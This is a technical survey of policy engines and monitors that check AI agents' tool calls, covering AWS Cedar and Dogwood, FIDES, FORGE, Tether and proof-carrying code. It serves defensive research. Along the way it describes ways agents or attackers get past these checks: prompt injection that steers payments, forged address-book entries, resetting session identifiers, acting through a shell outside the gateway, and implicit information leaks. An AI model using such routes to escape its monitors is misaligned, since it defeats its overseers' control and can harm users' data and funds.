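AWS released Cedar, an open-source language for access rules, in 2023. In December 2025 it launched Policy in AgentCore, which applies Cedar to AI agents. AgentCore is AWS's platform for running agents, and its gateway forwards their calls to remote tools. Before forwarding a call, the gateway sends the user's identity, the tool's name and the arguments to a policy engine, which allows or denies the call.

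AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* treats the language model as untrusted and places the check outside both the agent and the tools. Cedar has two kinds of rule, `permit` and `forbid`. The engine allows a call only if at least one permit rule applies and no forbid rule does. For example, a shop permits refunds under $500 and forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order:

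- A $600 refund fails because no rule permits it.
- A $40 refund after 100 days fails because the forbid rule overrides the permit rule.
- A $40 refund after ten days goes through.

The order of the rules makes no difference. The gateway also hides any tool that the rules would always deny, leaving it off the agent's tool list.

Cedar can check the values inside a call. Mellafe Zuvic found that popular agent frameworks don't do this by default. However, some of those values come from the model. In one of AWS's examples, a rule permits a bulk discount for platinum customers who order at least 50 items. The customer's tier comes from a login token that the model cannot change, but the model writes the quantity. Cedar will refuse a call with a quantity of 40. If the model writes 50 for a platinum customer who ordered five, Cedar will allow the call, and the discount tool has to catch the mistake.

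AWS also wrote a mathematical model of Cedar's engine, now in the proof assistant Lean, and proved safety and correctness properties of the model. According to AWS's *Introducing Cedar, an open-source language for access control* (2023), the company tests whether the working Rust code matches the model. Unlike seL4's proof, which covers the C code itself, Cedar's proofs cover only the model, so a bug in the Rust code could remain if the tests miss it.

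### An edit that looks stricter

Cedar has no loops and no memory of earlier requests. Software can therefore translate a set of rules into a logical formula and check every possible request at once. AWS uses this analysis to find mistakes before the rules take effect. One faulty rule permits refunds only for customers whose tier is both gold and platinum, which is impossible. Another permits discounts on orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100 items, which covers every order. The analysis also finds conflicts between rules. If one rule lets gold customers get refunds below $100 and another forbids them refunds below $500, gold customers get no refunds.

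The analysis can also compare two versions of a policy. Suppose a shop permits a bulk discount on orders of at least 50 items, unless the order includes a limited-edition product. Somebody then changes the exception to "unless the order includes a limited-edition product and the quantity is over 200". With q for the quantity and L for "includes a limited-edition product", the two versions are:

Before: q ≥ 50 and not L

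After: q ≥ 50 and not (L and q > 200)

The new version allows more discounts, even though it has an extra condition, because that condition narrows the exception. The shop now gives the discount on limited-edition orders of 50 to 200 items, such as an order for 73, which it would have refused before. Cedar's analysis reports that the new policy is more permissive for discounts and equivalent for refunds, but somebody at the shop still has to decide whether the change was intended.

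### Rules about sequences

A Cedar policy is like a security automaton that never changes state, because it gives the same answer to the same request whatever happened before. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes failures that such a policy misses. An agent might look up a customer's account, make up a different account number and transfer money to it. It might also get stuck in a loop and make dozens of trades, each within the limit for a single trade.

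In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an open-source language that adds conditions about past events to Cedar. The gateway keeps a history for each session, which is a series of related calls. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* lists three kinds of event: a request when the engine authorises a call, a response when the tool succeeds, and an error when the engine denies the call or the tool fails. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* describes four operators for querying this history:

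| Operator | What it finds | Example of a rule |
|---|---|---|
| `formerly` | Whether an event happened within a period | Transfer money only to an account that a lookup returned in the past hour |
| `count_within` | How many times it happened | Make at most three transfers in five minutes |
| `count_distinct_within` | How many different values occurred | Pay at most five different recipients a day |
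| `sum_within` | The total of a value | Keep transfers below $3,000 in five minutes |

The managed service has a slightly different list. AWS's *Temporal policies* includes `since`, which tests whether a condition has held since an earlier event, and does not list a distinct count. A company can use `since` to make an approval valid for only one payment.

The lookup rule in the table stops the agent from paying an account number it has made up, but it gives less protection against prompt injection. In AWS's example, the lookup tool takes a customer number and returns that customer's account. An attacker who is also a customer could use planted text to make the agent look up the attacker's account and then pay it, and the rule would allow the payment.

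Dogwood's operators are based on metric first-order temporal logic, which researchers had already used to monitor other software. *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool*, by Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, gives a rule that adds up a user's withdrawals. The rule must include the time point of each withdrawal, or the logic would count two withdrawals of the same amount as one. AWS's rule for adding up transfers also includes the time point.

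### Three transfers at once

Agents often send several tool calls without waiting for the replies. Suppose a company caps transfers at $5,000, and its agent sends three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment. The company could add up either the responses or the requests. A response appears in the history only after a transfer has gone through, while the request appears as soon as the engine authorises it, and the total includes the request under consideration. InfoQ reports AWS's comparison of the two rules, which works out as follows:

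| Transfer | Total of responses | Decision | Total of requests | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $0 | Allow | $2,000 | Allow |
| Second | $0 | Allow | $4,000 | Allow |
| Third | $0 | Allow | $6,000 | Deny |

Under the first rule $6,000 leaves the account, although the policy reads like a $5,000 cap. The two policies differ by one word.

*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) states the general conditions under which a gate prevents every violation. Every action has to pass through the gate, the gate has to reject every unsafe action, and a failure of the gate has to block the action. Decisions and their effects also have to happen one at a time, so that the gate works from an accurate history. If calls can overlap, the policy needs a separate argument for why that is safe.

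AgentCore handles one authorisation at a time in each session, but an earlier transfer may still be in progress when the engine evaluates the next request. Adding up requests is safe because the total authorised can never be less than the total transferred, but a failed transfer still uses up part of the allowance.

AWS's rule for single-use approvals seems to have the same weakness. It permits a transfer if no other transfer has produced a response since the approval. If the agent sends two transfers together after one approval, the engine evaluates the second before the first has produced a response, so both should pass. AWS matches on responses because if the rule matched on requests, each transfer's own request would block it.

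### What Dogwood gives up

Cedar's analysis does not work on temporal conditions, so a company that uses them can no longer formally analyse its whole policy. According to InfoQ, this is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. The engine also has to store the history, and a decision can take longer as the history grows.

The loss matters because temporal rules are easy to get wrong. In AWS's walkthrough for a private bank, the rule meant to cap an agent's trades at $60,000 per session is a permit rule. Another permit rule allows any trade for which the agent has fetched a price in the past 30 seconds. A trade needs only one permit, so if the bank installed both rules, an agent with a recent price could trade past the cap. With plain Cedar rules, a comparison would have shown that adding a permit rule can never reduce what the agent may do. The cap in AWS's documentation is a forbid rule,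 which works as intended. The walkthrough's last rule is meant to stop trading after 15 minutes without contact from a human adviser, but as printed it permits trading only after those 15 minutes have passed.

In December 2026, AWS previewed Greenlight, a service that helps companies write policies for agents. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) reports that Greenlight uses automated reasoning to flag conflicting rules and find routes to resources the agent should not reach. It isn't clear whether this analysis covers temporal conditions.

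The open-source Dogwood interpreter is not meant for production. InfoQ reports that AWS offers it for exploring and testing the language, while AgentCore runs Dogwood policies as a managed service. Anyone running Dogwood independently would need trustworthy timestamps, authenticated events, durable storage and a way to keep each customer's history separate.

### Ways around the gateway

AWS describes temporal policies as impossible to bypass whatever the agent does, but it warns in its documentation that a limit on the number of calls is not a security control against a determined caller, because the caller supplies the session identifier and can start a new session with an empty history. A harness that sets the identifier in fixed code would prevent this, but an agent that can write and run its own programs might be able to choose a new identifier.

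The gateway also governs only the calls that pass through it. A coding agent with a shell can delete files or contact a website directly, so the gateway alone does not provide complete mediation. AWS's Strands Box, released as a developer preview in October 2026, is meant to close this gap on the user's computer. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) describes an operating-system sandbox with four checkpoints, for shell commands, Python code, tool servers and network traffic. A local Dogwood engine makes the decision at each checkpoint, and all four checkpoints write to one history. A rule can therefore block web requests after the agent has read customer data, whether the agent read it with a shell command or a Python script.

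Dogwood rules don't cover files that the user shares directly with the agent, because those files bypass the policy engine. Strands Box also has a larger trusted computing base than a plain sandbox, because that base includes the interpreters and the software that intercepts traffic. Marc Brooker, an AWS engineer who wrote about the design, acknowledges that a bug in this code could let an agent bypass the policy.

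### Tests on recorded attacks

AWS's material explains how the product works but doesn't measure how many attacks it stops. Research on similar systems gives some indication. AgentSpec and Progent, for example, check an agent's tool calls against written rules. An AgentSpec rule combines a trigger, a condition and a response, and Ferrando notes that its developers evaluated it on several kinds of agent. In Suresh and Gao's comparison, agents completed fewer tasks under Progent, with rules written by the agent's own model, than under AgentCap's hand-written policies.

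Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, describe both as languages for judging the current call. They used MonPoly and the family of logic that Dogwood is based on to test whether rules about a run's history would catch more attacks. They replayed recorded runs rather than running agents. The recordings came from AgentDojo and from STAC, a collection of 483 attacks that combine individually harmless steps.

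Kekatos and colleagues' five general rules each required approval before a risky kind of action, such as deleting data or sending money. The rules flagged 71.8% of the STAC attacks and 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o. They also flagged 29.3% of the AgentDojo runs without an attack, and 79.2% of those in banking. The researchers consider the rules too imprecise for automatic blocking.

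Part of the problem was that the recordings lacked information the rules needed. AgentDojo gives the user only one message, at the start, so the user never has a chance to approve anything. The rule "no payment without approval" flagged every payment, as a simple keyword filter would have. VeriMon, a formally verified monitor, gave exactly the same results as MonPoly on STAC, so verifying the monitor didn't make up for the missing information. In τ-bench, which tests customer service without attacks, users gave permission before a change in 52.5% of the recorded runs.

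More specific rules worked better. Compared with flagging every payment, flagging only payments to recipients who had never appeared in earlier account data reduced false alarms in banking from 44.0% to 24.0%, while detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. The false-alarm rates come from only 25 attack-free banking runs with GPT-4o, but the reduction also held when Kekatos and colleagues pooled the 700 such runs from all the recorded models.

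Kekatos and colleagues then attacked their own rule. They added one line to each recording that listed the attacker's account as if it came from an address book, and 94% of the banking runs that the rule had flagged now passed. They fixed this by accepting an account number only if it came in reply to a lookup that the agent had made. After the fix, none of these attacks worked, and the rule caught as many of the original attacks as before. Dogwood's lookup rule has a similar safeguard, because it reads a named field from a particular tool's recorded response. Neither safeguard helps if the attacker controls the tool that answers the lookup.

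A replay also cannot show what an agent would do after a refusal. Ferrando tested live blocking, but with scripted actions instead of a language model. One monitor required recent approval and a recent backup before a repair to a computer system. The other checked the destination and contents of outgoing reports. Each monitor alone let through two of the six unsafe requests, and the two together let through none. Neither blocked any of the 28 safe requests. Ferrando chose the cases to exercise both monitors, so the result shows that they complement each other, but it doesn't show how often they would stop real attacks.

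In another test, the agent needed approval to send a report about a particular incident. When Ferrando removed the incident's identity from the history, the monitor accepted approval for one incident as approval for another. When the monitor received only the calls to the reporting server, it blocked both legitimate reports, because the approvals had happened in a local tool whose calls it did not receive. A company that puts its approval step outside the gateway would have the same problem.

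## Tether: a verified monitor for shell commands

The payroll rule also blocks an email about the office party, because its monitor tracks the agent's actions, not the data in each email. Information-flow labels, which mark data as secret or untrustworthy, allow a more precise rule because they stay with the data when a program copies or combines it. Tether, a system from researchers at Google DeepMind, Google and two American universities, uses these labels to monitor agents that run shell commands.

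### Labels and their order

The theory comes from Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. Operating systems of the time controlled who could open a file, but mostly not where its contents went afterwards. Denning gives every file, variable and user a label and defines which labels data may flow between. A simple military system has four:

unclassified → confidential → secret → top secret

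Data may move right but never left. When a program combines data from two sources, the result takes the lowest label that both sources may flow to, which is called their join. A report that draws on a confidential file and a secret file is therefore secret.

Labels don't have to be ranked in a single order. In another of Denning's examples, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records, and each label is a set of these categories. Data labelled {medical, financial} may flow only to places whose labels include both categories. A system can also give each item two labels, one for secrecy and one for trustworthiness.

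Denning requires that if data may flow from A to B and from B to C, it may also flow from A to C. A sequence of steps is therefore secure if every step is secure, so a monitor that keeps its labels up to date can check one step at a time, however long the agent runs.

Information can also flow without being copied. If b starts at 1 and a program runs `if a = 0 then b := 0`, the final value of b shows whether a was zero, even if the assignment never ran. Denning calls this an implicit flow. An agent could leak a secret this way by sending a harmless message only if a confidential file contains a certain name. The monitors in this section track explicit flows, where data moves, and don't fully prevent implicit ones.

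### Labels on tool calls

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that attaches two labels to the data an agent's tools return. One label records whether the data is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. If a text is based on two documents, only people who may read both documents may read the text.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to answer some emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco has asked about the figures, which he isn't allowed to know yet. Once the agent has read both emails, the permitted readers of anything it writes are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it cannot reply to Marco on its own.

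Nobody can reliably determine which part of a model's input influenced its output. FIDES therefore keeps one label for the whole conversation, the join of the labels on everything in it, and gives that label to whatever the model writes. FIDES lets an agent take a consequential action only if the conversation is trusted, and send data only to people allowed to read it.

Under these rules, one untrusted email can stop an agent from sending anything for the rest of its task. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted results in variables. The model receives only a variable's name, which it can pass to another tool. It can forward three emails this way without reading them. If the task needs a summary, a second model with no access to tools reads the emails, as in TACIT, and puts its answer in another variable. FIDES can also reveal a yes-or-no answer to the main model, because one bit is unlikely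 to carry an attack.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack:

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

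No attacks succeeded against either agent with checks, compared with 152 against the ordinary agent without them. Costa and colleagues manually reviewed the results and excluded actions their policy allowed, such as Slack messages without links, so "no attacks succeeded" means that no attack broke the policy. They also marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, whereas a company has to choose its labels without knowing where attacks will arrive.

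Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as an experimental feature of its Agent Framework, a package for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) warns that FIDES treats the output of any unlabeled tool as trusted and public. A developer who forgets a label therefore weakens the protection without causing an error.

FORGE, from Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, records how events depend on one another. Each message, tool call and result is a point in a graph, with links to the later events it may have influenced. Policies are written in Datalog, a logic language whose rules can refer to themselves. In words, one policy is:

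- An event is tainted if it is untrusted input.
- An event is tainted if it depends on a tainted event.
- Deny an action if it sends data outside, is tainted and depends on secret data.

The second rule follows a chain of any length. A similar pair of rules tracks secret data.

FORGE can also enforce policies that look at individual arguments. For AgentDojo, Palumbo and colleagues wrote one that checks whether the user asked for an action and where its destination came from, which lets an agent act after reading untrusted text. They compared it with FIDES's policy, using GPT-4o. Every set-up in the table also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results:

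| Added protection | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| A model selects the permitted tools at the start | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| FORGE with FIDES's policy | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| FORGE with its own policy | 0.9% | 62.5% |

The comparison used AgentDojo's standard agent, apparently without the variables that hide untrusted data, which puts FIDES at a disadvantage. FORGE's own policy still reduced the number of completed tasks by about a quarter. Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that FORGE enforces its policy if mediation is complete and the recorded events are accurate. The monitor covers only the tool calls and web requests that FORGE's software intercepts.

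### What the text of a shell command leaves out

FIDES and FORGE work best when each tool has a known effect. An email tool has a field for the recipient, so a monitor can compare the recipient with the labels on the message. A shell tool has only one field, the command. The command `python report.py` might read any file and contact any server, depending on what is in `report.py`, and the agent may have just written that file.

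Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, studied how much this matters for coding agents. They collected 1,361 rules from the instruction files of 64 popular software projects and sorted them by what a monitor would need to observe:

| What the rule depends on | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning or communication only | 17% | Explain your reasoning before making changes |
| The contents of a file | 38% | Prefer one way of declaring variables |
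| One operation | 29% | Never push to the main branch |
| Several operations or a flow of data | 16% | Run the tests before committing |

ActPlane enforces the last two kinds of rule inside the Linux kernel. It attaches labels to processes, files and network connections, so it can follow what a script does after the tool call has started. In a test of compliance with such rules, it resolved 2.0 to 3.2 times more violations than the alternatives, including FIDES's approach of labelling tool calls. It slowed agents by 1.9%.

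ActPlane decides on each operation as it happens. Tether lets the whole command run first, in a place where its changes don't count yet.

### A trial run for every command

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) explains its system using the example of an agent with access to a company's server inventory. The agent may read the inventory for local checks and may upload a harmless status report to GitHub, but the inventory must not leave the company. The agent proposes three commands, which would upload the report, copy the inventory over the report, and then upload the report again.

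The first and third commands are identical, character for character. A monitor that judges the text of each command separately, as a Cedar policy would, has to give both the same answer. Tether handles each command as follows:

1. It runs the command in a disposable layer on top of the real file system. The command can read the real files, but anything it writes goes into the layer. This step builds on Try, a tool from Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try*.
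2. It records the command's system calls, which are requests to the kernel for operations such as opening a file. A local proxy holds each outgoing network request.
3. It translates the system calls and network requests into abstract actions. There are 11 kinds, including reading, copying, deleting, uploading and gaining administrator rights.
4. It checks each action against the policy and updates the labels.
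5. If the policy allows every action, Tether commits the changes to the real file system. Otherwise it discards the layer.

For each network request, the proxy checks everything the command has done so far, then releases or drops the request. It can't hold requests until the command finishes, because the command may need a reply before it can continue.

In the example, the inventory starts with the label Sensitive and the report with the label Public. One rule allows uploads only of public files:

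| Command | Abstract action | Report's label before | Decision | Report's label after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | upload(report, GitHub) | Public | Allow | Public |
| Copy the inventory over the report | copy(inventory, report) | Public | Allow | Sensitive |
| Upload the report | upload(report, GitHub) | Sensitive | Refuse | Sensitive |

The same rule works if the inventory passes through several temporary files, because each copy carries the label. Dogwood logs events but does not label files, so it needs a separate pattern for each possible number of copies. Tether still allows the agent to upload another report that it copied from a public template.

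Besides the label on each file, Tether keeps a label T for everything the agent has read so far. With ⊔ for the join, the main updates are:

- Reading a file: T becomes T ⊔ label(file).
- Writing to a file: label(file) becomes label(file) ⊔ T.
- Copying a file: label(destination) becomes label(source) ⊔ label(destination folder).

Copying a file leaves T unchanged because the model never receives the contents. An agent can therefore copy a sensitive file and still send messages. If a command prints the file, the model receives the text and T rises.

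System calls don't show how a program used what it read. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as influenced by the first, even if the script wrote only the date. This can cause false alarms, but it prevents Tether from missing a flow between two files whose use it has recorded.

### What the team proved and what it tested

Tether's policy language is embedded in Lean, the proof assistant that AWS used for Cedar. Tether's proofs and running monitor use the same definitions, unlike Cedar's, but the monitor still depends on Lean's compiler.

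Some of the proofs apply to every policy in the language. A rule that allows an action can't override another rule that denies it. If one policy requires a second, no rule in the first can bypass the second. The order of the rules doesn't matter, and a denied action leaves all the labels unchanged.

These properties don't show that a particular policy is any good. The policy in the experiments has 24 rules and long lists of paths and servers, so a reader could easily overlook a mistake. Sistla and colleagues therefore proved seven invariants for it, which hold for every sequence of allowed actions, however long:

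1. If the agent starts without secret data, none ever enters its context.
2. After the agent has read sensitive, secret or untrusted data, it cannot gain administrator rights.
3. The agent cannot change protected system files, apart from listed exceptions.
4. After it has read sensitive, secret or untrusted data, it loses those exceptions too, except for cache files.
5. Secret data stays on local machines, and sensitive data reaches only local machines and the application's own services.
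6. No data reaches a server on the blocklist.
7. If a task has a list of approved servers, the agent can contact only those, local machines and the application's own services.

The proofs work by induction, like the proof that a car can always stop. For example, the agent's own label T never reaches Secret because, if it is Sensitive or lower before an action, it is still Sensitive or lower afterwards. Only reading a file or receiving data from the network can raise T, and the policy refuses both when the source is Secret. The join of two labels that are at most Sensitive is also at most Sensitive. Sistla and colleagues had a language model write the proofs, then checked them with Lean.

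These theorems are about abstract actions, and the translation from system calls to abstract actions has no proof. If Tether failed to detect that a command had read the inventory, the report would keep its Public label and the upload would go through, without contradicting any theorem. The theorems also rely on correct starting labels. If nobody marks a password file as secret, the policy may let the agent read it.

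The team tested the translation in two ways. In the first, a program generated random chains of file operations and worked out the correct labels. It then ran each chain using randomly chosen Linux commands and system calls, and compared Tether's labels and decisions with the correct ones.

In the second, an agent based on Gemini 3.8 Flash tried to get around the monitor in ten tasks, with up to 15 rounds for each. The attack success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions of Tether, as the team repaired the gaps the tests exposed. Another model discarded any command outside Tether's scope before the monitor received it, so the zero applies only to commands within that scope. A stronger attacker might still find gaps there.

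Tether's trusted computing base is large. It includes the Linux kernel, the tracing software, the file-system layer, the network proxy and the code that infers actions, as well as Lean.

### Replaying recorded attacks

Sistla and colleagues evaluated Tether on recorded runs from two Linux benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest for system administration and LinuxArena for software engineering in simulated production systems. The agent does only its assigned task in benign runs, but also pursues a harmful side task in adversarial runs.

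They replayed each command inside Tether and compared the results with Auto Mode, a monitor in Claude Code that uses a language model to review commands before they run. Auto Mode used Claude Sonnet 5, once with its default instructions and once with Tether's policy added as text:

| Benchmark | Monitor | Attacks blocked | Benign runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
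| MonitoringBenchHonest | Auto Mode, default | 173 of 199 | 77 of 218 (35.3%) |
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Auto Mode with the policy | 164 of 199 | 32 of 218 (14.7%) |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| LinuxArena | Auto Mode, default | 142 of 145 | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
| LinuxArena | Auto Mode with the policy | 143 of 145 | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |

Tether blocked all 344 attacks and stopped 74 of 1,590 benign runs (4.7%). Auto Mode blocked 91.6% of the attacks by default and 89.2% with the policy. Auto Mode missed attacks whose effects were not visible in the command, and it sometimes gave different verdicts on the same run.

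On LinuxArena, however, Auto Mode with the policy missed only two attacks and stopped a third as many benign runs as Tether did. Across both benchmarks, it stopped 55 benign runs, compared with Tether's 74. A company that worries more about interruptions than about an occasional missed attack might reasonably prefer Auto Mode with the policy.

The result of 344 out of 344 is less impressive than it looks because of how the team selected the runs. They first removed runs that needed outside services they couldn't imitate and runs they couldn't replay to the end. From the rest, they kept only those in which every action ran in the foreground, could be recorded and was a kind Tether models. This excluded attacks that broke no rule about files, networks or privileges. A language model can at least try to recognise such attacks, so the selection also favours Tether in the comparison with Auto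 Mode.

The policy also had the advantage of being tuned on benchmark runs. A language model drafted it, and the team tested and revised each draft until the policy satisfied the invariants without blocking too much benign work. They don't describe holding back separate runs for the final test. They set the labels and permitted servers from the description of each main task, without using the harmful side task. Even so, Tether may well block more legitimate work on tasks it was not tuned for.

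Of the 74 benign runs that Tether stopped, 50 involved unrequested changes to protected files, often while installing software. Another seven contacted a server not declared in the task. Sistla and colleagues consider these refusals correct and suggest that Tether could prompt the user instead. In the other 17, a command such as a search through the whole disk opened secret files. Tether treated the agent as having read them and blocked what it did next.

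A false-alarm rate of 4.7% could still mean many interruptions in ordinary use, where attacks are rare. Suppose one run in 1,000 is an attack. In 100,000 runs, Tether would stop the 100 attacks and about 4,650 harmless runs, so roughly 98% of its alarms would be false. Like Kekatos and colleagues' replays, the test also doesn't measure how agents and attackers would respond to a refusal.

Tether is also not ready for everyday use. Its tracing tool slowed the experiments considerably, and Tether decrypts secure web traffic only for the mock services used in the tests. Sistla and colleagues suggest replacements for both parts.

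### Attacks visible only in the meaning of content

Many of the runs the team left out used background processes or databases, whose internal workings Tether doesn't model. Tether can still detect when a command starts a background process or connects to a database. A stricter policy that blocks both, or asks the user about them, would intercept another 36.3% of the runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 71.5% in LinuxArena. Sistla and colleagues don't report how much legitimate work this policy would stop, but it could be a lot, since many programming tasks need a database.

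Other runs required a judgement about content, which no monitor of this kind can make. Sistla and colleagues found that these made up 28.2% of the runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% in LinuxArena. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a website's login page. The agent must be able to edit the file that checks passwords. One edit could fix the fault, and another could make the site accept any password. Both edits write to the same permitted file, contact no server and involve no secret data, so Tether would infer the same action and labels for each.

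More detailed labels wouldn't help, because the harm comes from what the new code does. Sistla and colleagues suggest adding a trusted language model that reads the content and reports an abstract action, such as "weakens a security check". The policy could then block that action like any other, but the guarantee would hold only when the model classified the code correctly.

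## Proof-carrying code, from packet filters to the Linux kernel

Tether has to do a trial run of each command because the text of a command doesn't reveal its effects. Proof-carrying code needs no trial run because the host checks a proof that comes with the program. Necula and Lee built such a system in 1996 for code that runs inside an operating system kernel, and researchers have recently revived the idea for Linux.

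### From code to formula to proof

Code inside the kernel can overwrite any data on the computer. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, describe how a kernel can nevertheless accept machine code from a stranger:

1. The host publishes a safety policy. It defines which operations are dangerous and what must be true before each one, what the program may assume when it starts (the precondition), and which logical rules a proof may use.
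2. The producer runs a generator that turns the program into a logical formula, the verification condition. If this formula is true, every dangerous operation is safe on every possible run.
3. The producer proves the formula, using any tools that work, and attaches the proof to the machine code.
4. The host runs its own copy of the generator on the code it received. A proof checker then tests whether the attached proof establishes that formula.
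5. If the proof passes, the host runs the code as often as it likes without further checks.

The fourth step makes tampering harmless. If somebody alters the code, the formula normally changes and the old proof no longer fits. If somebody alters both the code and the proof so that they still match, the new code also obeys the policy. The host therefore doesn't need to know who wrote either. The checker took about five pages of C.

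### Updating one table entry

In Necula and Lee's example, the kernel keeps a table with an entry for each user's program. An entry consists of two 8-byte words, a tag and a data word. A program may read both words of its own entry, but may change the data only if the tag is not zero. The kernel calls the program's code with the address *a* of the right entry, so the precondition is:

can-read(a) and can-read(a + 8) and (if memory[a] ≠ 0 then can-write(a + 8))

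This simplified program adds one to the data word when the tag allows it:

```
1  tag := memory[a]
2  data := memory[a + 8]
3  if tag = 0, go to line 5
4  memory[a + 8] := data + 1
5  stop
```

The generator starts at the last line and works backwards, collecting what the rest of the program needs:

| Starting from line | What must be true |
|---|---|
| 5 | Nothing |
| 4 | can-write(a + 8) |
| 3 | If tag ≠ 0 then can-write(a + 8) |
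| 2 | can-read(a + 8), and if tag ≠ 0 then can-write(a + 8) |
| 1 | can-read(a), can-read(a + 8), and if memory[a] ≠ 0 then can-write(a + 8) |

In the last row, the generator replaces the tag with memory[a] because line 1 reads the tag from there. The verification condition is that the precondition implies this row for any address and memory contents. The proof is easy because the row's three requirements are the three parts of the precondition.

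If a hostile producer deletes line 3, the program needs can-write(a + 8) unconditionally, which doesn't follow from the precondition because the tag might be zero. No valid proof exists, so the kernel rejects the code. It would also reject a safe program whose producer had failed to find a proof.

Necula and Lee deliberately made their own version harder to follow. It reorders the instructions and reaches the tag by adding 8 to the address and then subtracting 8. The proof has to show that this gives back the original address, which is true on a 64-bit processor only if that address was a valid 64-bit number. Checking the proof took 1.4 milliseconds.

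### Four packet filters

The main experiment used packet filters, small programs that examine each incoming network packet and decide whether to pass it to an application. The policy allowed a filter to read only the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, to write only to the scratch area, and to jump only forwards. A program that never jumps backwards cannot loop, so the last rule guarantees that the filter finishes.

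| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | Code and proof together | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet (IP) packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.78 ms |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.07 ms |
| IP or address-lookup packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.35 ms |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.71 ms |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. When the theorem prover needed no help, it produced each one in five to ten seconds.

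Necula and Lee then ran the filters on 200,000 recorded packets from a busy university network. The BSD Packet Filter, which interprets each filter and checks its memory accesses as it runs, was about ten times slower than the proved filters. Necula's 1997 paper *Proof-Carrying Code*, which gives more of the theory, reports that filters in the safe programming language Modula-3 took about twice as long as the proved ones. The proved filters ran about 25% faster than filters protected by software fault isolation, which inserts checks into machine code.

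The 25% figure is the best measure of what the proofs saved, because both versions started from the same hand-written assembly code. The larger gains came partly from hand-tuning. The 25% comparison still isn't exact, because the fault-isolated filters could read a fixed 2,048-byte block whatever the packet's length.

Checking the proof takes time at the start. For the TCP filter, the time saved running the filter made up for this after 1,200 packets compared with the interpreter and after 28,000 compared with fault isolation. At the network's rate of about 1,000 packets per second, that took roughly one second for the interpreter comparison and half a minute for fault isolation.

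Necula and Lee also proved the safety of a 39-instruction checksum routine that ran twice as fast as the kernel's standard C version. Because the routine has a loop, the proof needed an invariant, as in ModelPlex. Their prover couldn't find one, so they had to write it by hand.

### Software agents in the 1990s

In the 1990s, "agent" often meant a mobile agent, a program that moves from one computer to another and runs on each. *Security for Mobile Agents* describes an agent that a travel agency programs to look for a flight. A customer sends it to United Airlines' server, where it searches the flight database, and it then carries the results to American Airlines' server and searches there. Each airline has to run an outsider's program on a server that holds its own data.

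Necula and Lee's system suits this problem, and in 1998 they published a version for mobile agents. Besides memory safety, they described policies that limit which data an agent may access, limit its use of resources, and protect data abstractions, so that the agent must use certain values only in approved ways. For example, a system may represent an open file as a number. An agent that adds one to the number might reach somebody else's file, and a proof can rule that out. Capability systems such as seL4 prevent the same kind of forgery.

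A limit on running time can work like the memory rules. Suppose an airline allows 1,000 instructions, and the agent compares 100 fares using at most six instructions each. The policy adds an imaginary counter that goes up by one with every instruction. The producer supplies the invariant "after i fares, the counter is at most 6i" and proves that each round of the loop preserves it. The search therefore takes at most 600 instructions, plus a few for starting and finishing. The counter exists only in the proof, so it doesn't slow the agent down.

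*Proof-Carrying Code*, a later textbook chapter by Necula with the same title as the 1997 paper, works through the rule that an agent may not send anything over the network after reading a local file. Schneider's security automata enforce such a rule by stopping the program. Necula instead adds an imaginary record of past events to the logic. Wherever the program calls the send operation, the verification condition requires that this record contain no earlier read. A program that reads and then sends therefore never starts, though sending before reading is allowed. If the order depends on the input, the program can keep track of whether it has read a file and test this before sending. Its producer then has to prove only that the test is in the right places.

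In principle, proofs can enforce any safety policy that an interpreter could enforce with run-time checks. They can also cover properties that are awkward to check at run time, such as whether an interrupt routine always finishes within a set number of instructions.

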